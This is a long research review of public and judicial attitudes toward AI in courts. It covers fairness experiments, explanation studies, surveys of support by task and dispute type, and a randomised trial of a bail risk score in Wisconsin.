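Across the three settings, participants thought decisions were fairest when a human used AI but still did the full analysis, and least fair when AI decided alone. The fairness rating was 0.20 points higher with a human who usually relied on AI than with AI alone, and another 0.36 points higher when the human always did the full analysis. So participants cared about whether the human did the analysis, not just about who had the power to decide.

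Yet participants rated the human who usually relied on the algorithm almost as highly as the human who did everything, at 4.84 against 4.89. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found no statistically significant difference between the two. They calculated that the smallest difference they could reliably detect was about a quarter of a point, so a modest preference for the fully human procedure may exist. They did find such a preference, of 0.29 points, in school admission. The human who usually relied on the algorithm still analysed some cases, and the experiment did not include one who never did. The result therefore shows that participants tolerated a good deal of delegation, but not necessarily that they would accept a human who approved every decision without analysing the case.

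People who disliked AI alone gave their highest rating to a procedure that includes it, partly because they expected the combination of human and algorithm to be the most accurate. Participants rated its accuracy 5.2 out of 7, against 4.90 for the human alone and 4.83 for the algorithm alone. Someone who distrusts both a tired judge and a crude points table may reasonably hope that using both will catch some of the mistakes either would make alone.

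Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study thought the algorithm about as accurate as the human but still found it less fair, so expected accuracy did not explain their dislike of AI deciding alone. This fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' estimate that beliefs about accuracy explained more than a quarter of the gap. The two studies used different settings and samples, so either account could be right for courts. If Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's is right, publishing good accuracy figures would not be enough to make people comfortable with an AI judge.

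In the policing results, however, a human officer working alone scored no better than the algorithm. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suspect that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced trust in officers. How much a human reassures people presumably depends on what they think of that human. A defendant who believes the local judge is prejudiced may find the judge's final say the least reassuring part of the process.

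Who decides may also matter less when little is at stake. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues told 329 participants that either a lecturer or an AI system had allocated university course topics. The process was identical in both cases, and participants' perceptions depended on whether they liked the outcome, not on who had supposedly decided. Chen and colleagues could not show whether the decision-maker matters when bail is granted, because John Smith was always denied bail in their study.

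Courts most commonly use an algorithm to advise a judge, and the evidence on this arrangement is thinner than these experiments might suggest. Ric Simmons studied it in 2018, but later accounts of his results differ. Chen and colleagues cite the study as finding people sceptical of judges who use predictive algorithms, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that its 600 participants saw bail decisions as equally fair with or without a "computer program". In an experiment by Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, participants thought somewhat less of a judge who consulted AI than of one who used expertise alone, which supports the sceptical reading. A court that introduces AI is usually adding it to a human judge's decisions, which is a different change from adding a human to decisions made by AI.

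### A signature or a reason

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested something close to a court's choice between offering a human signature and offering a proper explanation. Their 4,250 participants in Germany read official letters about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother seeking a bilingual daycare place and a student applying for a master's course. Some letters carried an official's signature. The others were unsigned and stated that the decision was fully automated.

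The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. Some gave none. Others mentioned only the "applicable regulations", which did not explain the decision, or set out the general criteria without applying them. The most informative letters applied the criteria to the mother's case. One version said that the daycare centres she had chosen had no free places. Another said that she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away. Computer scientists call the second kind a counterfactual explanation, because it describes what would have needed to be different for the result to change.

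When the letter gave no reasons, people rated the signed version about 0.58 points fairer than the automated one on a seven-point scale. The gap shrank to 0.17 points when the letter gave a specific reason and to 0.21 when it gave a counterfactual explanation. In the refugee and university cases, the gap was no longer statistically detectable. Individual reasons improved the ratings of both kinds of letter, but they improved those of automated letters more.

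In Henning and Langenbach's regression, a specific reason raised the score of a signed letter by 0.82 points. The increase was 0.39 points larger for an automated letter, but automation itself lowered the score by 0.58. An automated letter with a specific reason therefore scored about 0.64 points higher than a signed letter with none (0.82 + 0.39 − 0.58, with rounding). If people react to court rulings in the same way, a court would gain more acceptance from explaining a decision than from having someone sign it. It is far from certain that they do, since a refused daycare place is much less serious than a prison sentence. The signature also indicated that a human had made the decision, and a judge's signature beneath an AI system's recommendation might reassure people less.

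Chen and colleagues found that interpretability helped human and algorithmic decisions equally, whereas in the German experiment, giving individual reasons helped automated decisions more than human ones. The two experiments may have measured different things. The German applicants received a reason, while John Smith, the character in Chen and colleagues' story, could in principle work out how the judge had reached the decision but was never given a reason for it.

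The empty reference to "applicable regulations" also raised fairness ratings, by about 0.4 points for signed letters and 0.3 for automated ones. In the university case, a signed letter with the empty phrase was rated as fair as one with a specific reason, even though it didn't tell the student why she had failed or give her anything to challenge.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin have since tested explanations in a court setting. They asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine receiving an unfavourable ruling that a court had made with AI assistance. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales:

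| Measure | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

An explanation raised confidence by 1.4 points, similar to the 1.2-point gain from including a specific reason in an automated letter in Germany, though the two studies used different questions. Even with an explanation, emotional confidence stayed below the middle of the scale, and the average participant still leaned towards appealing.

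According to ResponseSource, the explanations worked mainly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanation and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, argues that an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them. This is plausible for someone who has just lost a case. All three groups had rulings that used AI, so comparing them cannot show how much trust a court loses by using AI, or how much a judge's involvement restores.

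### Whom people blame

A human final say also provides someone to hold responsible, though some legal scholars and ethicists worry that AI weakens this responsibility. A judge can point to the score after following a bad recommendation but has to explain rejecting a good one. The legal scholar Harry Surden argues that judges therefore have an incentive to adopt whatever the system recommends. If the public does assign blame this way, judges who have the final say are less independent than they appear.

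Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested the public's side of this argument. Participants read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who later drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decides without advice. In others, the judge receives advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either follows a recommendation for probation or rejects one for prison. Participants then rated how much they blamed the judge.

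The first experiment used two American samples of 923 and 1,842 people. Participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm about 9 per cent more than one who decided alone, and a judge who rejected it about 6 per cent more. The difference between following and rejecting the advice was not statistically significant, and an algorithm's advice had no different effect from a probation officer's. Participants blamed the algorithm when it was wrong, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

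These effects were small, and in a second experiment with 1,423 people they were too small to distinguish from zero. People's willingness to vote for the judge did not change either. The results suggest that following an algorithm neither protects a judge from public blame nor makes it much worse. The public's reaction therefore does not support the scholars' fear. Judges may still wrongly believe that the score protects them, and act on that belief.

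Ozer and colleagues also found that when the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, people with the most trust in experts assigned about 33 per cent more blame than those with the least. Most participants did not trust experts enough to blame the judge more for rejecting the advice than for deciding alone. Many of them may have thought it acceptable for a judge to ignore an algorithm.

People who blamed a judge for following the algorithm often thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment. The researchers estimated that this belief explained about 66 per cent of the extra blame, but the total effect was small and they caution that the result is fragile. One participant's reason was that judges "hold the office". On this view, judges do not fulfil their duty to decide by agreeing with someone else, even someone who is usually right.

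The drunk-driving story covers only one kind of mistake, a release that ends in harm. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test blame for unnecessary detention, since nobody learns how a detained person would have behaved if released. Public accountability might therefore make judges careful about harmful releases while doing little for a defendant whom the AI wrongly labels dangerous.

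### False reassurance

Showing that human oversight protects people requires evidence of what the reviewer does. Evidence that people want oversight is not enough, because their acceptance depends on what they believe about the reviewer.

Imagine two courts that each use the same AI system for 1,000 bail decisions a year. In each court, the system wrongly recommends detention for 100 people. The judge in the first court studies every file and releases 40 of those 100, while the judge in the second signs every recommendation. Both courts send out the same notice saying that a judge made the final decision with the help of AI. A survey of people who had read the notice would find equal support for the two courts, even though the second wrongly jails 40 more people a year.

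Some experimental results show how this could happen. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated a human who usually relied on the algorithm about as fair as one who did all the work. Henning and Langenbach's participants responded to a signature, and even to a phrase that contained no information. Whether judges' reviews catch errors is a separate empirical question, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review of the research that how judges respond to AI advice remains poorly understood. Public approval of a court's reviews cannot substitute for knowing what those reviews achieve.

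Reassurance may even remove a protection, because the Dublin researchers found that explanations lowered the intention to appeal. If a good explanation shows people that the ruling was sound, fewer of them will waste money on hopeless appeals. But a soothing explanation could also discourage somebody with strong grounds, and we can't tell from a fall in the average intention which people changed their minds. In the second of the two imaginary courts, an appeal is the wrongly detained person's best remaining chance of release, so a notice that made the 100 feel well treated would leave more of them in jail.

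Chen and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own proposal. A court could give people long hearings that never change the outcome, or comforting but untrue explanations. Participants might mistakenly rate such a court as fair, which researchers call false consciousness. This is a problem for all research that measures fairness by asking people how fair something seems, but it is especially awkward here because courts could use the findings to seem fair without being fair.

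People do care whether human review is real, though. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants gave higher ratings when told that the human always did the analysis. Fine and colleagues' participants reacted sharply when they read that a judge had relied entirely on AI. Ozer and colleagues found signs that people blame a judge who seems to have handed over the decision. But these participants knew how much the human had relied on the machine, which a defendant may never learn. So when people are falsely reassured, it is more because they can't see the reviewer's work than because they don't care about it.

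This also limits what opinion polls can justify. People who tell a pollster that a human should make the final decision on parole are probably imagining someone who reads the file, so their answer is weak support for a ten-second sign-off. If anything, the public's wish for oversight is an argument against a review that is only a formality.

### Does acceptance have value of its own?

A defender of human sign-off can reply that acceptance matters even when the reviewer corrects nothing. Courts need people to attend hearings, pay what they owe and obey rulings, and they cannot use the police to make everyone comply. Chen and colleagues cite the psychologist Tom Tyler's research showing that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair, and that litigants who think a procedure was fair are more likely to accept the result. If a judge's presence persuades more defendants to attend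 their hearings, it does some good, even if every decision is the same as the algorithm's.

The reply also has a political version. Henning and Langenbach point out that officials who expect public distrust may refuse to adopt automated systems that would be more accurate and more equitable. A human final say might make such a system acceptable, giving people better decisions than they would otherwise get. This benefit depends on the system actually being better, since a human final say would help win acceptance for a bad system just as easily.

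The most persuasive reply is based on respect rather than consequences. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Chen and colleagues quote, argues that law should treat people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. A judge who listens to the man charged with burglary, answers his argument about the missed hearing and then follows the risk score has shown him that respect, even if listening to him did not change the decision. He was entitled to that respect, and it would be odd to call it worthless because it did not lower the error rate.

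That defence covers a judge who listens and gives reasons, but not one who signs without reading, because the judge's attention is what shows the defendant respect. The only remaining benefits are obedience and political acceptance, and both depend on people believing in a review that did not take place. That belief may last for years, but it could end if the system makes a mistake that reaches the newspapers and somebody asks the judge what was in the file.

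## Does support differ between deciding cases and running a court?

Americans are much more willing to let AI help run a court than help decide a serious case. In a 2024 poll, 64 per cent of voters wanted their state's courts to use AI to translate documents, while only 26 per cent of adults in the 2026 Rutgers survey would let it assist with parole decisions. Support also varies with the type of dispute. Japanese participants, for example, wanted a human judge more for a divorce than for a traffic collision. Opinion on preparatory tasks, such as summarising a file, is less clear.

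### Support by task

The 64 per cent comes from the National Center for State Courts' *State of the State Courts* (2024), an online poll of 1,000 registered voters held from 9 to 12 December 2024. The pollsters told respondents that some court systems were considering AI "to increase their efficiency", then asked whether their own state courts should use it for each of four purposes.

| Purpose | In favour |
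|---|---|
| Making information more accessible by breaking down legal jargon | 71% |
| Translating court documents into other languages | 64% |
| Transcribing proceedings from an audio recording | 64% |
| Answering frequent questions through a chatbot | 63% |

The margin of error was 3.1 points, so the last three are level. Plain language probably came first because many people find courts hard to deal with alone. In the same poll, 46 per cent thought courts were failing to give people the information and help they need to represent themselves, and 27 per cent thought courts were doing this well. Support for plain-language AI rose to 77 per cent among voters who had represented themselves and 80 per cent among those involved in a criminal case. Some of this support may be a wish for help from any source, since 60 per cent would also let trained people without a law degree handle straightforward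 legal issues.

The wording favoured AI because voters heard about efficiency but not about risks, such as a wrong date in a translated summons. Nobody asked them about deciding cases. In the National Center's broader poll of November 2025, 51 per cent said AI would hurt state courts. The 64 per cent for translation and the 26 per cent for parole also come from different people answering different questions, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the task matters.

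Comparisons between tasks are fairer when people are asked about each task in the same way. Kieslich and colleagues cite a representative German survey by Brauner and others that covered 71 uses of AI. Respondents saw deciding legal cases as high-risk, with only limited benefits for society.

Support also varies within the judge's own work. In a 2021 online questionnaire, 269 people in Lithuania, more than half of them with some experience of court, chose the level of automation, from none to full, that would best ensure a fair verdict at each of four stages of a case: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an outcome, and carrying the decision out, for instance by writing it up. About 40 per cent chose the middle level for gathering information. Only 17 to 21 per cent chose it for each later stage, where a low level was the most popular answer.

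These respondents wanted about as little automation in writing up and issuing a decision as in choosing the outcome, although writing up and issuing sounds clerical, and lawyers wanted even less there than other people did. Respondents accepted the most automation in gathering information, a preparatory task that determines what the judge has to work with. The results may not hold for Lithuanians generally, because the researchers recruited people through a legal news site, Facebook groups and personal contacts. Respondents also answered before chatbots that can draft a judgment were widely available.

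### Support by type of dispute

The experiments on fairness and trust each used only a few stories, so they cannot show how opinion varies across the range of cases that reach a court. In *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, Fujita and Watamura (2026) covered much more of that range by asking 1,384 Japanese adults whether AI or a human should judge 46 disputes, each described in a single sentence. The scale ran from 1 (definitely AI) to 4 (definitely human) with no middle option, so an average of 2.5 means people leaned neither way overall.

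The averages ranged from 2.46 for two motorists who ran a red light and collided to 3.06 for a couple filing for divorce. Only the collision and an online scam (2.48) averaged below 2.5, which favours AI. People leaned towards a human for the other 44 disputes, though often only slightly.

Fujita and Watamura then used factor analysis, which finds questions people tend to answer alike, to sort the disputes into two groups. One group, which they call institutional, includes patent infringement, leaks of customer data, misleading advertisements and broken contracts. The other, which they call interpersonal, includes divorce, child custody, assault and murder. The average was 2.65 for institutional disputes and 2.89 for interpersonal ones, so people preferred a human on the whole even for institutional disputes, the kind that seems best suited to a machine.

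A gap of 0.24 points is small on a scale three points long, but it was consistent from person to person. If the individual gaps follow a bell curve, about four in five participants leaned further towards a human in interpersonal disputes. A person's general attitude mattered far more than the type of dispute. The first dimension in the factor analysis accounted for 57.3 per cent of the variation in answers, and the second for only 4.2 per cent. People's scores for the two groups also had a correlation of 0.805, where 1 is a perfect match, so someone who wanted a human judge for a divorce usually wanted one for a patent case as well.

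The ranking of disputes does not simply follow the severity of the likely punishment. Participants wanted a human more for the theft of a neighbour's valuables (2.94) than for an armed robbery (2.80) or large-scale drug trafficking (2.71). A fight in which someone got hurt scored 3.01, almost the same as murder at 3.02. The one-sentence stories did not mention penalties, however, so participants may not have thought about them. Fujita and Watamura suggest that people think quarrels between individuals need empathy and breaches of rules need consistency, which fits most of the ranking. A court that used the maximum sentence to decide which cases could involve AI would not match these participants' preferences.

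In December 2024, Fujita and Watamura repeated the exercise with 596 people and a five-point scale, on which 3 meant "neither". The table gives the averages for some of the disputes.

| Dispute | First survey (midpoint 2.5) | Second survey (midpoint 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision after running a red light | 2.46 | 2.43 |
| Online scam | 2.48 | 2.32 |
| Misuse of a patent or trademark | 2.52 | 2.33 |
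| Drink-driving | 2.71 | 2.27 |
| Armed robbery | 2.80 | 2.44 |
| Murder | 3.02 | 2.81 |
| Child custody | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Divorce | 3.06 | 3.23 |

Family disputes were again near the human end and rule-breaking by companies or drivers near the AI end, but responses overall shifted toward AI. Institutional disputes averaged 2.67, now on the AI side of the midpoint, as were most of the individual disputes, even murder. Interpersonal disputes averaged 3.12, barely on the human side. Japanese respondents leaned slightly against an AI judge for contract disputes in the first survey and slightly in favor of one in the second.

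Several things might explain the change. The first survey forced people to choose, and those with no strong view may have picked the familiar human. In the second, the researchers told participants beforehand whether each dispute was common or rare, and emotional or factual. They excluded 67 per cent of recruits, mostly for failing checks of their attention or their understanding of these instructions. Those who passed may have been more at ease with technology. The surveys therefore give stronger evidence of how the disputes rank by support for AI than of the level of support in any of them.

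People's expectations of AI were the strongest predictor of whether they accepted it, accounting for about 25 per cent of the variation in the second survey. The type of dispute accounted for about 2 per cent in a separate comparison. The researchers measured these expectations but did not try to change them, so raising expectations might not increase acceptance. Describing disputes as emotional or routine had some effect, but it depended on how the two descriptions were combined and on the participant's gender.

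Evidence from Britain offers a partial parallel. Seabrooke and colleagues asked 105 people whether they would use a large language model for legal advice, in a study covered by Sargeant's (2026) review for the Nuffield Foundation, *Artificial intelligence & justice*. Of these, 58 per cent would use one for a tenancy problem and 52 per cent for a traffic problem, compared with 39 per cent for a divorce. But only 25 per cent would use one for a civil dispute, which does not fit a simple divide between personal and impersonal matters. People may also be willing to take legal advice from a chatbot without wanting one as a judge.

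### Where judges draw the line

Many American federal judges already use AI, but few use it every day. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges and received 112 replies. About 38 per cent of those who replied did not use AI in their work. The rest used it at least occasionally, more often through tools built into legal research services such as Westlaw than through general tools such as ChatGPT. Legal research is a preparatory task, so these judges use AI for more than the court's paperwork.

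Judges with an interest in AI may have been more likely to reply. At the extreme, if none of the 390 judges who did not reply used AI, users would make up about 14 per cent of the whole sample, compared with 62 per cent of those who replied. Using AI also does not mean approving of it, since respondents were almost evenly split between optimism and concern. Jaitley and colleagues conclude that AI is not yet a routine part of most judges' decision-making.

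The best source on judges' reasons is *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, which reports on three focus groups held in 2025 with 12 judges from the United Kingdom. One judge could accept a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but struggled to see any role for AI in deciding whether someone goes to prison or loses their children. Another noted that the civil courts receive about 1.5 million small money claims a year, the vast majority of which never reach a judge, and thought AI could resolve many of the simple ones. For some of those claimants, the realistic alternative to AI may not be a hearing before a human judge.

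The judges in Solovey and colleagues' study also considered whether a court could undo a mistake. One would let AI handle extensions of time and other mundane matters because "if it goes wrong, it's reversible". Grouping decisions by the subject of the dispute would miss this distinction. In a custody case, a court can correct a wrongly refused extension within days, but it cannot give a parent back the months a child spent elsewhere.

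Where the judges drew the line also depended on the court. A trial judge has to work out who is telling the truth, which can come close to deciding the case, and the judge who sits in the county court put finding the facts "very much on the human side of the boundary". By the time of an appeal, another court has normally settled the facts, so AI could reasonably do the "extremely tedious" work of setting them out again.

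Some of the judges were more open to AI in sentencing than much of the public is. They thought it could analyse precedents and recommend a sentence, and one described human involvement in most minor sentencing as "negative", because each judge's preferences affect the result. Americans in Fine, Berthelot and Marsh's experiment disliked a judge's full reliance on AI even more in sentencing than in bail. One possible reason for the difference is that judges know how differently their colleagues sentence similar offenders, while someone reading a single story has no other sentences to compare it with.

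German evidence makes that explanation doubtful. In an experiment by Ludwig and colleagues that Sargeant summarises, 267 judges from Bavarian regional courts were much more sceptical than 298 members of the public about using AI in sentencing. Learning about unequal sentences made the public more accepting but did not change the judges' views, although the judges already knew about the problem. The British remarks may therefore reflect the views of a few individuals. Five of the 12 British judges sat in the Supreme Court and only one in the county court, so the group included few who decide large numbers of minor cases.

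Nearly all of the British judges' hopes and worries concerned summaries. They agreed that there is sometimes an impossible amount to read. One wanted AI to briefly summarize the paperwork and suggest an answer, which would save an estimated 10 per cent of that judge's time. Another had tried Microsoft's Copilot on a set of documents and "wouldn't be confident using it to summarize something that I didn't already know", but a judge who already knows the documents has little need of a summary.

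### Tasks that look administrative

Suppose a summary of the burglary defendant's file mentions the hearing he missed but leaves out a hospital letter explaining why. The judge reads the summary carefully, considers bail and detains him. The omission may have determined the outcome even though a human made the decision. A judge who read the whole file could have found the letter. One of the British judges made this point about browsing through case papers, where "you come across something that doesn't fit".

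Members of the British public react badly to such summaries. Sargeant reports two experiments by Tomlinson and colleagues about the Social Entitlement Chamber, a tribunal that hears appeals over welfare benefits. In the first, 1,186 people read about an appeal with or without an AI summary of the bundle, the file of documents that the judge works from. In the second, 1,242 people read about an appeal in which AI did or did not record and summarise the hearing.

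| Participants' view of the process | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| File summary: strongly agreed that the judge could make an informed decision | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| File summary: agreed that the process ensured fairness | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Hearing summary: agreed that the judge could make an informed decision | 30.4% | 19.0% |
| Hearing summary: agreed that the process ensured fairness | 23.3% | 14.5% |

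Comparing figures only within each experiment is safest. Without AI, 57.9 per cent of participants thought the process fair in the first experiment and 23.3 per cent in the second, a difference so large that the two figures may be based on different answers. In both experiments, ratings were lower with AI on every measure, including dignity, privacy and transparency. Many participants saw the tools as shortcuts that did not suit a judge's role, and some feared that the government could use them to manipulate cases.

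The summary of the file seems to have reduced support more than the summary of the hearing. One likely reason is that a judge who attended the hearing can notice errors in its summary, but may read only the summary of a file. If so, people were objecting to what the judge might miss, and a promise that the judge would still read the important documents might regain some of their support.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 64 per cent of American voters who wanted AI to transcribe proceedings, but the countries, tasks and questions all differed. American voters said whether they liked a stated goal, while British participants rated one version of a specific appeal, which made them think about what the person appealing might lose. The British participants were therefore closer to the position of someone with a case before the tribunal, although neither group had anything at stake.

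Research from Kenya suggests that part of the British reaction may have little to do with AI. Flanagan and colleagues asked 2,246 Kenyans about a judge who relied on a law clerk's legal analysis. Participants considered the decision just as legitimate when the clerk was an AI system as when the clerk was human. The judge had help in both cases, whereas the British study compared AI help with the usual process. British participants may therefore have been reacting partly to the judge delegating the reading, whether to AI or to a person. Sargeant, who also covers the Kenyan study, suggests other explanations, including different levels of trust in institutions. A British experiment with a third group, in which a human clerk summarised the file, would help separate these explanations.

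Human review of the AI's work may also limit the damage to trust. In research by Meers and colleagues on social care, people rated AI note-taking as less procedurally fair when nobody reviewed the notes. When a human reviewed them, trust was similar to that for notes taken by hand. But a social worker can compare the notes with a conversation that has just ended, while a judge checking the summary of a long file has to go back to the documents.

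Errors in summaries are common enough to matter. The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in Britain, has tested one tool that summarises interview transcripts, some of them 50 pages long, and another that searches and summarises its guidance on other countries. According to Sargeant, about 9 per cent of the outputs were inaccurate. Neither tool can decide a claim, and an official remains in the loop. But the evaluators had too few cases to check whether errors affected some groups more than others, and the 9 per cent figure does not show how many errors were trivial. A misspelt street name would seldom matter, but a wrong arrest date could make a truthful applicant seem to contradict himself.

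AI summaries can affect a criminal case before a judge sees it. In Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI*, the researcher Taka warns that police tools could "inadvertently add content to a witness statement", making a weak case look stronger and leading to a charge that should not have been brought. She does not document a case in which this happened. The government plans to have all police forces use AI to review and summarise evidence by 2027, so judges may increasingly receive files that software has already condensed.

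The risk of AI transcription depends largely on whether it comes before or after the decision. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* quotes the courts service for England and Wales as saying that its tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate and does not help to weigh the evidence. A judge who has just dictated a ruling knows what it should say and can correct the text. A transcript of a witness's evidence is riskier, because a judge who relies on it weeks later, or an appeal court that never heard the witness, may not notice a missing word.

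Triage, the sorting of cases as they arrive, can do harm without producing anything for a judge to check. The Administrative Justice Council (2026), which oversees the tribunal system in Britain, lists triage, document review and scheduling as jobs that AI could do. According to the Law Gazette, its report envisages systems that check whether a case meets the eligibility criteria, flag missing evidence and suggest the most suitable type of hearing. Flagging a missing form is helpful, and mistakes are easy to correct. But if the system wrongly marks a benefits appeal as ineligible and a busy clerk closes it, the appeal never reaches the judge whose final say was supposed to protect the person appealing.

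Triage tools may also make more mistakes for some groups than for others. Sargeant describes Mistica and colleagues' study of Smart Assist, a tool that sends requests for free legal help in Australia to the right team of lawyers. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of the tool's labels that are correct with the share of relevant cases it finds, and is 1 when the tool makes no mistakes. The general score was 0.671, but it was 0.638 for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and 0.540 for older people. In family law, one of the tool's strongest areas, the score was 0.793 overall and 0.545 for older people. Smart Assist serves a legal charity, not a court, but a court's triage system could have the same weakness, and an average score would not reveal it.

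These tasks fall short of a final decision, but they are not necessarily minor. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright calls summarising documents for a procedural application an "ancillary" task. That seems fair when the application is about which papers one side must hand over, but much less so when the summary covers the evidence in a custody dispute. The label has legal consequences because the European Union's AI Act exempts purely ancillary administrative tools from its rules for high-risk systems.

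A court could sort tasks better by asking what would happen if the AI got one wrong. The court usually discovers a mistake in a hearing reminder when somebody rings or fails to turn up, and it can then set a new date. But an omission from a summary may never be noticed. The same is true of an error in the translation of a defendant's statement, so a qualified person should compare the translation with the original.

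Courts have little published evidence for making such judgments. Sargeant found 45 AI tools in use or development in or around British justice, of which 38 had no published evaluation, including one whose evaluation was still under way. Of the 27 tools already live, only five had a published evaluation. The published evaluations mainly cover efficiency and how well the tool performs its task. Sargeant found no study of what happened to people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in British justice.

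The developers of 17 of the 45 tools report that a human reviews the output. The public record indicates no such review for ten tools and is unclear for the other 18. The developers' reports describe only how the tools are meant to work. Sargeant found no evaluation of a tool in use in Britain that tested whether the human review was effective.

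## What do judges do with AI advice?

The best evidence on judges who receive AI advice comes from two randomised trials, one of a risk score in Wisconsin and one of an AI assistant in Pakistan. When judges in Wisconsin saw the score, their bail decisions matched it in only about 6 more cases per 100, and errors hardly changed. In Pakistan, trained judges used the assistant a good deal and their courts resolved more cases, but the trial could not show whether the rulings were correct.

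### A risk score in Wisconsin

Researchers led by Harvard's Access to Justice Lab tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. This points table gives each arrested person two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest, and adds a warning flag if the risk of a violent offence is high. A separate formula, which reflects the county's own policies, turns the scores into a recommendation for either a signature bond (release on a promise to return) or cash bail (release after paying a deposit).

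*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which chance determined whether the official at a bail hearing received the advice. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the official a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the number was even. Staff calculated the scores in every case, so the researchers could compare all the decisions with the recommendations. The data cover 1,891 cases from the first year, counting only the first case for each person.

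The printout was one of several things the official had to consider in a short hearing. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, observed hearings that each took three to seven minutes, with 20 to 40 people in an afternoon. The official reread the charges and a police officer's sworn account, then heard from a prosecutor and a public defender, who might mention a job or family nearby. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the official usually ordered one. At one hearing that PBS Wisconsin covered, the prosecution wanted $300 in cash from a man who had missed a court date and had three cases pending. The official used the score as a tie-breaker, calling the decision "a close call" and choosing to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

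It is unclear how many officials took part in the trial. Court commissioners hold these hearings in Dane County. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a reanalysis of the 1,891 cases, refers to "the same human judge" deciding with and without the printout. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) refers to "Commissioners" in its summary of the final results but gives no number. There were probably few, since one commissioner handles a whole afternoon's hearings. The trial therefore covers many defendants but perhaps only a handful of decision-makers, and officials elsewhere might treat the score quite differently.

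The percentages below come from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published.

| | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the recommendation was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the recommendation was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

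In this table, commissioners who never saw the recommendation agreed with it 69.9 per cent of the time, as they were looking at much the same criminal record as the formula used. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi instead give 70 per cent as the rate at which judges who received the recommendations followed them. The effect of the advice is the difference between the two columns, which is 5.6 percentage points, a small but statistically significant amount.

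The table also shows why Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on decisions. The printout made commissioners stricter with people for whom the formula recommended cash bail and more lenient with the others, and the two changes almost cancelled out. When commissioners saw the advice and rejected it, they were more lenient than the formula in 162 of 232 cases.

### Did the score reduce errors?

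A commissioner can mistakenly release someone on a signature bond who then misses a hearing, or demand cash from someone who would have come back anyway. The court will find out about the first mistake, but the second stays hidden because of the selective labels problem. As D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

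Randomisation gets round this problem. Because chance determined who got the printout, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would attend court after a signature bond. Suppose that share is 60 in 100. If commissioners without the printout give signature bonds to 52 of those 60 people, they demand cash needlessly from 8. If commissioners with the printout give signature bonds to 51, they demand cash needlessly from 9. The true share is unknown, but the difference would still be one person if it were 55 or 70.

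In the real trial, 51.6 per cent of cases without the printout ended in a signature bond and no missed hearing, compared with 51.1 per cent of cases with it. So the printout was associated with about half a percentage point more needless cash bail. Signature bonds followed by a missed hearing made up 23.1 per cent of cases without the printout and 23.3 per cent with it. Together, these two kinds of error were less than one percentage point more common with the printout.

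That simple calculation has a margin of error of roughly seven points, so it could miss a modest improvement or harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between defendants and found no significant change in errors for missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes. This held for men and women and for white and non-white defendants.

The researchers also asked what would have happened if the county had simply followed the formula. No case in the trial was decided that way, so they could only work out a range of possible error rates.

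| | Commissioner alone | Commissioner with score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Errors, compared with commissioner alone | – | No significant difference | More needless cash bail, and more errors overall in predicting violent crime |

Whether the score alone does worse than the commissioner depends partly on how bad each kind of error is. For missed hearings, the commissioner does clearly better only if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. For violent crime, the commissioner does better even if needless cash bail is only 0.35 times as bad as a violent offence. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score alone was clearly better.

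The researchers looked retrospectively for the best rule the county could have used to decide when to show commissioners the score, using new crimes as the outcome. That rule would have shown them the printout only for people with fairly high scores and the violence flag, and it would have cut errors by about one percentage point.

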